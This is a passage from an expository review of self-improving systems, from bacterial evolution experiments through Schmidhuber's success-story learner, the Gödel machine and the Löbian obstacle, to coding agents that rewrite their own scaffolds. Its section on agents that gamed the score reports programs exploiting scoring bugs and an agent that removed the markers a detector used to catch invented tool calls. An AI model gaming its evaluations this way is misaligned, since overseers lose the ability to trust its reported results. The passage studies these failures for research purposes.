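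They suggest that the cause may be a piece of mobile DNA that inserted itself in many places in this population's genome. Such insertions usually disrupt a gene more severely than a single-letter change does, which may leave fewer ways to make small corrections. They stress that this is a conjecture. If it is right, the problem was the kind of mutation available to Ara+1. Blind mutation alone can't explain the problem, because the populations that kept improving also mutated blindly.

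Another of the twelve populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate, which the broth contains but the ancestor couldn't use. This changed the competition so much that the standard fitness test no longer worked, so the later measurements exclude this population. The fitted curves therefore omit perhaps the most striking change in the experiment.

Every flask contained citrate from the first day, but only one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use it. Most of the other eleven kept getting better at competing for glucose. A population adapting by blind mutation can therefore improve for decades without evolving a useful ability that another population evolves under the same conditions.

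### Selection for useful mutations

Lenski's bacteria also provided early evidence that selection can favour the ability to adapt. Akst reported in *Evolvability, observed* that the most successful strains had the greatest potential for further adaptation. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) designed an experiment to select for this ability directly.

They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can take two forms. One makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of still broth, while the other makes no cellulose. The researchers required each lineage to switch back and forth by mutation:

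1. Start a tube with a single cellulose-making cell and leave it for six days.
2. Look for descendants that have stopped making cellulose, and start a new tube with one of them.
3. After three days, look for descendants that make cellulose again, and return to step 1 with one of them.
4. Whenever a lineage fails to produce the required form, end it and replace it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

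Selection therefore favoured cells that grew well within a tube and, over several tubes, lineages whose descendants could switch again.

The experiment lasted three years and began with four groups of eight lineages. One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, a lineage with a damaged DNA repair gene took over, and its mutation rate was at least 300 times higher than normal throughout the genome. The remaining group, which completed 80 switches, evolved a more precise mechanism.

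At first, mutations in many different genes made the lineages in that group switch. Later, most switches involved a single regulatory gene, particularly a sequence of seven DNA letters near its start. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the seven-letter sequence makes the cell misread the rest of the gene. This disables the gene, which makes the cell produce cellulose. Losing the extra copy restores the gene. Gaining two more also restores it, because the 21 extra letters divide evenly into threes.

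Repeated sequences also make copying errors more likely, because the DNA strands can slip and line up with the wrong copy. With five extra copies, the gene mutated this way more than 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor, while the mutation rate in the rest of the genome was unchanged. As this mechanism spread, the share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

This result required no foresight. Before the mechanism took over, the gene had collected 24 mutations, each producing the form needed at the time. Several of them made cells transcribe the gene more actively, and Barnett and colleagues found that the more actively cells transcribed it, the more often it slipped. Selection among lineages then favoured those that switched more reliably.

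In a second experiment, the researchers used smaller populations and allowed only 24 hours per switch. They started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy of the sequence. Every lineage that made its first switch by losing that copy died in the next round. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

Faster switching may also have led to other improvements. In the first experiment, among switches from making cellulose to not making it, 21 per cent of those involving the repeated sequence carried further mutations, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Two of these mutations together raised the fitness of cellulose-making cells by about 40 per cent. Barnett and colleagues think lineages that switch early have more time to adapt in other ways.

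The mutations were still blind, since no cell edited the gene in response to detecting that it needed to switch. But this blind process had improved its own ability to adapt. Past selection had changed where mutations were likely to happen, so random errors now produced useful changes more often.

The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* says the experiment proved that evolvability can itself evolve. That seems fair for these conditions, but the precise mechanism appeared in only one of the four groups. Barnett and colleagues also call their selection regime contrived. All four groups would have died out early if they had not replaced failed lineages with successful ones. They expect similar selection in nature mainly where challenges recur, as when disease-causing bacteria repeatedly face an immune system.

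The mechanism also improves only changes between two forms that the lineage has already taken many times. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024), a study of digital organisms, found that changes to the likelihood of particular mutations helped populations readapt to familiar environments, while higher mutation rates helped them adapt to entirely new ones.

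### A self-description that nobody inspects

A bacterium's genome is a self-description, like von Neumann's blueprint, and needs a working cell to read it. But no part of the cell simulates the effects of a change before making it, or studies the genome to find out why growth is slow.

Cells check newly copied DNA and repair errors, which is perhaps the closest they come to inspecting themselves. These checks can detect that a copy differs from the original, but not that the original could be better. In two of Barnett and colleagues' groups, the lineages that took over had damaged repair genes, so less checking went along with better survival.

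The bacteria have a self-description but no introspection, though the threshold argument links the two. Most of the populations Lenski and colleagues tested were still improving after 60,000 generations. This is strong evidence against the claim that blind modification must stall or degrade within tens of thousands of rounds.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an AI has to simulate itself, rather than just copy its own description, because language models are symbolic and have no physical parts to assemble. But the programs in Avida are also symbolic, and they adapt through copying, mutation and selection. So being symbolic isn't enough to show that a language model needs introspection, though it may need it for some other reason.

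The bacteria depend on an unusually good evaluator. Growth in the flask is both the test and the goal, and the test applies to every cell, every day, with almost no added work. A program with a noisy benchmark has no comparable test. A defender of the claim that blind self-modification stalls could therefore argue that the bacteria aren't improving themselves autonomously, because the environment selects which mutations survive. But anyone who argues this accepts that blind changes can keep producing gains when the evaluator is good enough.

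The rate of improvement is a more serious problem. Average fitness took about 25 years to rise by roughly 70 per cent, and the last 5.1 per cent took more than eight of those years. A company whose coding agent improved this slowly would probably say that the agent had stalled. However, the experiment had no informed improver for comparison, so it can't show how much of the slowness comes from blind mutation. If useful mutations help less in fitter strains, an improver that could choose its mutations would face shrinking gains too.

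An unbounded curve can fit the data so far even if fitness has a limit. The measurements are evidence against a ceiling near 1.70, but a much higher one could have produced almost the same results up to generation 60,000. Lenski and colleagues note that even millions of generations ahead, the power law implies physically plausible growth rates, within the range that some bacteria reach in ideal conditions. But growth can't accelerate forever, so the power law must eventually fail.

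## Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm and Gödel machine

In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues built learners that changed themselves almost blindly, measured the results, and undid the changes that hadn't helped. His Gödel machine of 2003, which nobody has fully built, can read its own code and rewrites it only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Both designs are meant to keep real gains and discard apparent ones, but the Gödel machine has much more access to its own workings.

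### The success-story criterion

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that collects rewards over a single life. Its *policy* is the set of rules or probabilities that govern what it does next. Before changing part of the policy, the learner saves the old version on a stack so it can undo its changes, starting with the newest. The *success-story algorithm* determines at occasional checkpoints which changes to undo.

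Write $R(t)$ for the total reward up to time $t$, and $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_k$ for the times of the surviving changes, oldest first. After a checkpoint at time $t$, the survivors always satisfy

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \cdots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}$$

Each fraction is the average reward per time step from a different starting point up to now. A change survives only if the average since that change is higher than the averages since each earlier surviving change and since the start of the learner's life.

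Suppose a learner has a total reward of 50 at time 100. It made one change at time 40, when its total was 10, and another at time 80, when its total was 40.

| Starting point | Reward since then | Time since then | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Change at time 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Change at time 80 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |

The learner tests the newest change first. The average since time 80 is 0.50, which is below the 0.67 since time 40, so the learner restores the policy it had before time 80. It then tests the change at time 40 and keeps it because 0.67 is higher than 0.50. If the newest change had passed, the learner could have stopped, because the older one would also have passed.

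The clock never restarts, so the poor results after time 80 still count against the change at time 40. Time spent on learning counts too, so a change that makes the learner spend longer modifying itself has to bring enough extra reward to make up for that time. But a change also gets credit for rewards from later changes it made possible. In Clune and colleagues' experiments with digital organisms, mutation rates evolved too low because survival depended on their effects over a few generations. The success-story criterion can measure a change's effects over a much longer period.

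### A policy that edits itself

The algorithm works with many ways of proposing changes. In one version, the learner has a *self-modifying policy*, a policy that also determines how the learner changes it. Schmidhuber and colleagues tested this version with a table of probabilities for 50 program cells. Each cell can hold a whole number from 0 to 6, which stands for an instruction or one of its arguments. The learner draws numbers at random according to the table and carries out the resulting instructions.

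Four of the seven instructions add, subtract, multiply or copy numbers, and a fifth jumps back to the first cell. The sixth, IncProb, raises one probability in the table by 15 per cent and rescales the others in that cell. The seventh ends a series of changes, and a new series can't begin until the learner has earned more rewards.

All numbers are equally likely at first, so the first changes are random. But the table determines how often IncProb occurs and which probabilities it raises, and IncProb can change those parts of the table too.

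None of the seven instructions reads the table or the size of the rewards, so these changes are blind by the definition used here. Schmidhuber's 1994 report *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* says that such a system can evolve "smart" search strategies, unlike methods that rely on fixed random mutation. A search strategy can be smart in this sense even if the changes are blind. In the bacteria that Barnett and colleagues studied, past selection made useful mutations more likely although no cell inspected its genes, and selection can change a table of probabilities in the same way.

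In one experiment, the learner received three random numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and had to put the answer to a task in a particular memory cell. The tasks became gradually harder, from computing $x+y$ to computing $(x+y-z)^8$. After about 100 million trials, the learner computed the last function almost perfectly. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimated that random search would have needed about $10^{17}$ trials. The learner had modified itself about 500,000 times, and only about 200 of those modifications survived.

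The comparison with random search exaggerates what self-modification achieved, because the learner practised on easier functions, while the random search would have started with the hardest. The learner used IncProb much more often soon after the start and much less often near the end, when there was little left to learn. This suggests it adjusted its own rate of change. But the researchers said it was hard to tell how far it had learned to modify itself better, so the experiment is only weak evidence of recursive improvement.

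### What undoing changes adds

A maze experiment shows the algorithm's contribution more clearly, because Schmidhuber and colleagues ran the same learner with and without it. The maze was 23 by 23 squares, and the number of goals increased from four to seven over 40 rounds. The learner looked for short programs that led to each goal, starting with those that had high probability and ran quickly. When a program succeeded, the learner raised the probabilities of its instructions.

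| Result over the whole run | Without the algorithm | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Steps used | 1.82 million | 873,000 |
| Changes still in force at the end | 996 | 63 |

The researchers chose the best learning rate for each version separately. The algorithm also made this choice less important. With it, the learner solved every task at every rate they tried, but without it, the learner could not reach many goals at high rates.

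At one point, the learner had adapted so closely to the simplest program for reaching the fifth goal that it had trouble finding the sixth. The best program for the sixth goal differed only in its last instruction, but the learner's earlier success had made that instruction unlikely. As time passed without new rewards, the learner's average reward since the latest changes fell, and the algorithm undid those changes. The learner then found the sixth goal sooner than it otherwise would have, even though it had no information about what was wrong with its policy.

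### What the criterion guarantees

The criterion guarantees that, as of the latest checkpoint, average reward has been higher since each surviving change. This holds in any environment, but a learner that keeps no changes also satisfies the criterion. Schmidhuber and colleagues say that the algorithm doesn't guarantee that reward will keep rising or that the learner will find the best policy, and they give no estimate of how quickly the learner will improve.

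They do argue that a learner "cannot help getting better" if lasting improvements are possible and no instruction's probability can fall to zero. In the experiment with functions, the minimum probability was 0.001. This minimum serves a similar purpose to the minimum step size that keeps Rudolph's self-adaptive searches from getting permanently stuck. Both systems keep trying changes, though a useful change may take impractically long to appear.

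The criterion also can't establish that a change caused the gains that followed it. Suppose a learner earns a reward of 0.2 per step, makes a useless change at time 50, and then makes a good change at time 60 that raises the reward to 0.8 per step, with no checkpoint between the two changes. At time 100, its average reward is 0.68 since time 50, compared with 0.44 since the start, so the criterion keeps the useless change along with the good one.

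The learner may also keep a useless change because the environment became easier, or undo a useful one because the environment became harder. If rewards keep falling whatever the learner does, no change can survive. But competition doesn't always have this effect. In another experiment, three agents chased one another, gaining a point for each catch and losing one each time they were caught. All three found changes after which their average losses shrank, even though their opponents kept improving.

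### A proof before every rewrite

The Gödel machine tests a change before making it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, possible environments, initial code and goal. The code can include a description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print itself.

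The Gödel machine has far more access to its own workings than the success-story learner, but its access is limited. For example, reading a rapidly changing counter may change its value, so the machine sometimes has to work out the value indirectly.

The machine replaces its code when it finds a proof of a *target theorem*, which has the form

$$u(\text{switch to the new program}) > u(\text{keep running the current one})$$

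Here $u$ is usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, with the computation used taken into account. The current program would keep searching for proofs, so the right-hand side accounts for every better rewrite the machine might find later.

Suppose the current task program would earn 100 on its own, and the machine is considering a replacement that would earn 120 but end the search for proofs. Under a rule that accepted any improvement, the machine would switch. But if continuing the search would bring an expected total of 145, the target theorem, which states that switching now is better than continuing to search, is false, and a machine with true axioms could not prove it.

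Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal" in the sense that making it now is better than waiting for the proof search to produce an alternative. The new program need not be the best one that exists. The result depends on the axioms, the goal and the initial method of searching for proofs. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistency is not enough. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can make a harmful rewrite based on a valid proof.

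The Gödel machine can rewrite its own goal, but only after proving that the change is better by its current goal. A Eurisko heuristic earned a high rating by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. A Gödel machine could not prove such a trick useful unless its goal, as written, rewarded it. If the goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and pressing a lever forever achieves that, the machine may delete its proof searcher and keep pressing. It would then stop improving because no further change could increase its reward.

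### Why the machine may never change

The first obstacle is the time needed to find a proof. The machine tests *proof techniques*, short programs that write proofs, using the same general method as the learner in the maze. It gives longer techniques lower probabilities and works in phases. In phase $i$, it runs every technique whose probability $P$ is at least $2^{-i}$, for up to $2^iP$ steps.

For example, a technique with a probability of 1 in 1,024 that needs 1,000 steps will succeed in phase 20, by which time the whole search has used at most about two million steps. If the probability is 1 in $2^{100}$, the machine won't try the technique until phase 100, which has a budget of more than $10^{30}$ steps. A technique can read the machine's code and use what it finds, but the initial order of the search doesn't depend on that code.

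Some rewrites may be useful even if no proof of their usefulness exists. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can construct environments and goals for which the Gödel machine never proves any target theorem. It then runs its original program forever and also spends computing time on the proof search. In response to worries about Rice's theorem, he says the machine ignores rewrites it can't prove useful.

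Schmidhuber argues that many useful proofs could still be easy, because the machine only has to show which option is better, not calculate the value of either. In his example, a robot finds the fridge empty at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8.30. It can prove that it should leave now without first finding the best route. For cases like this, he suggests a weaker target theorem, which requires only that the rewrite won't make things worse.

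### The Löbian obstacle

Some of the most important rewrites, such as changes to the proof searcher, create a more basic difficulty. The new version will make further rewrites based on its own proofs, so to show that the change is safe, the current version must prove that whatever its successor proves will be true. It usually can't do this if both versions use the same axioms, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

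*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent similar to a Gödel machine. The agent has a safe default action and a separate component that suggests alternatives. It accepts a suggestion only if the suggestion comes with a proof that the action is at least as good as the default.

From outside, the design seems obviously safe. The agent either takes the default action or has a proof that its choice is no worse. But this argument assumes that the agent's proofs establish only true statements. An agent with axioms $T$ that wants to use the same argument for a successor with the same axioms would have to prove, for the relevant statements $\varphi$, that

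$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi$$

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 says that $T$ can prove this only if it can already prove $\varphi$ itself. The proof uses self-reference, as Kleene's theorem does. Suppose $T$ proves the conditional above. There is a sentence $\psi$ that, according to $T$, is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". The argument then has four steps, all of which $T$ can carry out:

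1. If $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves the equivalent sentence, "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$".
2. If $T$ proves $\psi$, it can check that proof, so it also proves that it proves $\psi$. Together with step 1, this means that it proves $\varphi$.
3. By the original assumption, $\varphi$ is then true. So $T$ has shown that if it proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$.
4. This is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ has proved $\psi$. It can now use step 3 to conclude $\varphi$.

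If $T$ could supply the missing premise by proving that its proofs were reliable for every claim of the form "this action is at least as good as the default", it could also prove that every possible action was at least as good as the default, including disastrous ones.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger of trusting a successor too much with the example of an agent that has to press a button at some point but doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will, so waiting seems safe. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. They call this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that can't prove its successor reliable presses the button at once, so the Löbian obstacle sometimes prevents a worse mistake.

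### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is a hierarchy of theories, each with an extra axiom stating that proofs in the theory below it are reliable. An agent that starts at level seven can approve a successor at level six, and so on down to level zero, so it can justify only seven rewrites. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* states the general rule that an agent can formally trust only a strictly weaker reasoning system. An agent using this hierarchy can examine itself fully and still run out of rewrites it can justify, even if better programs remain.

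Other researchers have found an infinite sequence of theories, each of which can trust the next, so the rewrites can continue indefinitely. According to Fallenstein and Soares, this works for claims that a computer can check up to any given time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time $t$". They show how to express some comparisons of long-term reward in this form, provided the rewards are computable and the total weight on future rewards is finite. This is more promising than the ladder, though the agent can still trust its successors only about certain kinds of statements.

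One could also limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting it prove theorems but not act on them. In a self-modifying machine, this might mean that some code remains off limits. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* describes restricting an agent to proving that an action is safe up to a fixed depth of reasoning. That avoids the self-reference but fails when the agent needs to reason more deeply.

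A different approach is to give up certainty. *Logical inductors*, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about their own reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system that makes revisable estimates might be able to trust itself, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply. But Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system ran into almost the same procrastination paradox.

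Another option is to change the logic itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when applied to agents that reason about themselves, and offers two alternatives that avoid this. Such proposals may let the machine trust a successor, but they don't help it find useful rewrites.

The obstacle doesn't prevent every rewrite. In the lever example, the machine can calculate, without relying on future proofs, the result of pressing the lever forever. The obstacle is greatest for rewrites that change how the machine will judge later rewrites, and recursive self-improvement needs rewrites of this kind. Zhang and colleagues proved that a version of their introspective program is equivalent to the Gödel machine, so that version faces the same obstacle.

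### Measuring a change or proving its value

A success-story learner avoids the Löbian obstacle because it doesn't have to predict how a changed version of itself will behave. It tries the change and can return to the old policy if the results are poor. This works only if the policy can't alter the test that decides whether a change is kept. In Schmidhuber's design, the policy can influence when a checkpoint occurs, but it can't change the test or erase the record of past rewards.

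However, measurement has drawbacks that proof can avoid. The learner must put up with a bad change until the next checkpoint, and it can't undo a change that destroys it. For example, a robot can't safely learn by trial whether a new policy will drive it off a cliff. Schmidhuber also points out that measuring the full long-term value of a single behaviour could take a machine's entire life. In such cases, a proof could evaluate a change when experiments can't.

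The Gödel machine has a stronger guarantee, but so far only the success-story algorithm has produced gains in experiments. Those experiments used small tasks with clear rewards. They showed that almost blind changes can accumulate and that a learner can escape some traps by undoing earlier changes, but not that such a learner could improve indefinitely.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in software verification and language models makes it worth asking self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each change. Zhang and colleagues note that most practical systems use statistical tests instead of proofs.

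To keep its gains, a system needs a reliable way to distinguish good changes from bad ones. The Gödel machine would do this by analysing its own code, if it could find proofs that the changes were good. The success-story learner does it with less certainty, by measuring reward over a long period without reading its code.

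## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

Since 2023, researchers have built agents that read and rewrite their own source code, as the Gödel machine would. A language model writes the changes. Unlike the Gödel machine, these agents judge each change by testing it, as the success-story learner did.

A coding agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the ordinary code around it. The scaffold contains the prompts, the tools for reading and editing files, and the control code that determines when to call the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that update the model's weights from agents that update the scaffold, which is usually faster and easier to reverse. STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and their successors change only the scaffold. The model's weights and the benchmark stay fixed, and usually so does the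 outer search program that picks which version to edit next.

Lu treats the frozen model and the benchmark's feedback as fixed resources. Lu's theorem, described earlier, then implies that a better scaffold can only make the agent faster, more economical or more reliable.

### STOP, an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that improves other programs. It takes a program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since this improver is itself a program, it can also be its own input. If $L$ is the language model and $\hat{u}$ the score, each round computes

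$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

An improver's score is the average score of other programs after it has worked on them. In the main experiment, those programs had to learn a hidden rule about ten-bit strings from examples, some of which had wrong labels.

With GPT-4, the average score on fresh problems rose over the first few rounds. One improved version also beat the original improver on five tasks not used to develop it. On one of these, a standard logic problem called 3-SAT, the score rose from 21 to 75 per cent. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3 per cent or more.

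All three models had access to the improver's source code and a description of the score, so access can't explain the difference. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas, such as using a genetic algorithm, but wrote code that was too simple or wrong. Eurisko had a similar problem when it edited its own control code.

Some GPT-3.5 runs of STOP got stuck at a suboptimal fixed point, even though the process had full access to the improver's code. When most proposals did harm, the process could select an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged, since doing no damage to other programs was enough to outscore the harmful ones. When this improver ran on itself, it returned itself, so nothing changed in any later round. The process could not return to an earlier improver because STOP keeps only one at a time.

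### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) saw two weaknesses in earlier designs. First, skill at the test problems might not carry over to self-modification, as may have happened with Perry's program. They therefore tested their agents on programming, since editing one's own code is also a programming task. Second, a single line of versions can get stuck. They mention the Gödel Agent (Yin and colleagues, 2024) as an example of both weaknesses. It uses one system to solve tasks and rewrite itself, but has no open-ended search over many versions.

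The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing or replacing whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's source code and the log of a task it failed, together with the task's hidden tests and their results. It writes a request for one general improvement.
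3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The search program tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Suppose an agent solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

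$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be picked. Every agent that scores below 100 per cent has some chance of being picked.

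The agent can rewrite its tools, prompts and control code, but not the search program, the archive rules or the model that diagnoses its failures. A later agent may carry out a requested change better than its ancestors could, but the same version of o1 always makes those requests.

### Scores, cost and transfer

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, and an agent must change the project's code so hidden tests pass. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in six languages. Each search ran for 80 rounds and produced one new agent per round. The table compares the first agent with the best one.

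| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
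| Polyglot agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The first agent did equally well on the Polyglot tasks used in the search and on the full benchmark, but the best agent scored seven points lower on the full benchmark than on the search tasks. Some of the best agent's gain therefore came from luck or from fitting particular tasks, as one would expect when picking the highest of many noisy scores.

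The strongest evidence of real improvement is that the SWE-bench agent scored nearly as high on Polyglot as the agent from the Polyglot search, although the SWE-bench search never used Polyglot. The SWE-bench agent also worked well with other language models, whereas the Polyglot agent's gains depended much more on the model. With either version of Claude, the Polyglot agent solved only about three more of the 225 tasks than the initial agent did. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this as generalisation too, but the gain is too small to be strong evidence of it.

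Transfer between programming languages went better. An agent from a search using only Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as an agent from a search using all six.

The SWE-bench search took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agent it produced scored close to OpenHands, a human-designed agent that scored 51.0 per cent on the same 200 tasks. OpenHands was then the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced.

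### What the ablations removed

An *ablation* is a repeat of an experiment with one part taken out. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report three.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the second row, the first agent made every edit. Later agents still got better at programming, but the gains came early and then tapered off. Only 32.5 per cent of the new SWE-bench agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent in the full system. Both differences suggest that the full system's agents had become better at modifying agents. This is firmer evidence of recursive improvement than Schmidhuber's experiments, because it compares a changing improver with a fixed one.

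The version without an archive, in the last row, gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, so a run without an archive does stall much earlier. But this ablation also stops the scores from influencing the search. The search always continues from the newest working agent, even if that agent is worse than its parent, and almost any search would do badly under that rule.

The version that always edits the best agent is a fairer test of what the archive adds, since it still uses the scores and differs only in that it cannot return to weaker agents. It scored about ten points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and eight points lower on Polyglot.

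These gaps are less certain than they look. An eight-point gap on the 50 Polyglot tasks is a difference of only four tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot were fairly consistent, averaging 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but that check didn't cover the ablations. Each version also had the same number of rounds but not the same budget. On SWE-bench, the version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive each cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system. Some of that difference may be because the full system produced more working agents, which go on to longer and more expensive tests.

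### How weaker agents led to the best one

The best SWE-bench agent descended from the first one through six edits:

1. It checks that a solution changes the project's real code and not just its tests, and tries again if it doesn't.
2. It can view selected lines of a file.
3. It can replace an exact piece of text without rewriting the whole file.
4. It summarises the conversation when it gets too long for the language model.
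5. It produces several solutions and picks the best.
6. It shows the model its earlier attempts and their test results before the next try.

Along this line, the new agents in rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have lost both agents and their descendants. The archive kept them, and a later descendant outscored every agent before it. The third edit produced agent 24, which became the ancestor of many others.

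Either of the two agents may have scored lower by chance, since an agent that can solve 40 per cent of tasks like these will often score anywhere from 34 to 46 per cent on a test of 60 tasks. The archive is useful whether or not they were really worse, because it keeps weaker versions that lead to better ones as well as good versions that had an unlucky test.

The second dip also shows that the search was still finding better agents in the last third of the run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept finding them.

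### Agents that gamed the score

STOP produced an early example of a score that rose without real improvement. The scoring code was written for answers in a particular format. One program returned them in a different format, and the code calculated an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce limits on the number of model calls, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them.

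Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a clearer case in a separate run of 150 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its results instead of using the tool, and the run aimed to stop this. The agent's code added a marker to the log each time it really used a tool, and the scoring program looked for copies of that marker in the model's own text. One agent scored a perfect 2 after only two edits in its line of descent, because the second edit removed the markers. The model could still invent tool calls, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. Another agent actually reduced the problem and scored 1.67.

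Such gaming was more common when the agents could read the code that detected the imaginary calls. Letting an agent see more therefore doesn't always help it improve. Information about its own failures can help it fix them, but if it can see how the test works, it can also pass without fixing anything.

In the main runs, o1 saw the hidden tests, so it could have leaked the answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. The SWE-bench agent's good result on Polyglot is also evidence against a leak.

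### Sharing discoveries between branches

An archive structured as a family tree can slow a search. If one branch discovers a useful tool and another discovers a better way of testing, no agent has both unless one branch happens to repeat the other's discovery.

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by choosing two parents per round and letting each read the other's past edits and failure logs. They preferred high-scoring parents that solved different tasks from other agents. For comparison, they ran a tree-shaped search, modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, that produced the same number of agents. The group search reached 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 88.3 per cent on Polyglot, against 56.7 and 68.3 per cent for the tree search.

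Of the nine tracked tools that had brought large improvements, the best agent from the group search had eight and the best agent from the tree search had five. The tree search had also discovered the other four, but on branches that didn't lead to its best agent. Its failure to combine these tools explains some of the lost progress without any reference to blindness.

The size of the advantage is harder to judge. The two searches chose parents by different rules, so sharing may not account for the whole gap. The SWE-bench scores may also come from different sets of tasks, since 71.0 per cent is possible on the full set of 500 but not on the smaller set of 60, while 56.7 per cent is possible on 60 but not on 500. Both searches also switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through. The switch doesn't favour either search, but it is an outside change, so the rise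 in scores doesn't count as sustained improvement under the working definition.

### Other results from 2026

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest Polyglot score. Its search raised a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent by changing only the model's scaffold. The search chose parents by the method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants do. A search that levels off at this score may do so because the benchmark has few unsolved tasks left.

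Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, measured much smaller gains under stricter conditions. They ran each search 12 times and scored the final agents on tasks that the search had never used. Their method, which estimates how good an edit is from its text before testing it, gained four to eight points over the starting scaffold, depending on the model and benchmark. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents gained four to seven.

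The larger gains elsewhere may still be real, because the starting scaffold in these experiments could already run tests and retry, and it began above 80 per cent on one of the two benchmarks. Luck also affected the results. The standard deviation between runs of the same search was roughly two to five points, so a single run can't establish a difference of that size. The best of 96 early edits gained only two to three points, which suggests that the longer searches built on earlier changes rather than just picking a lucky one.

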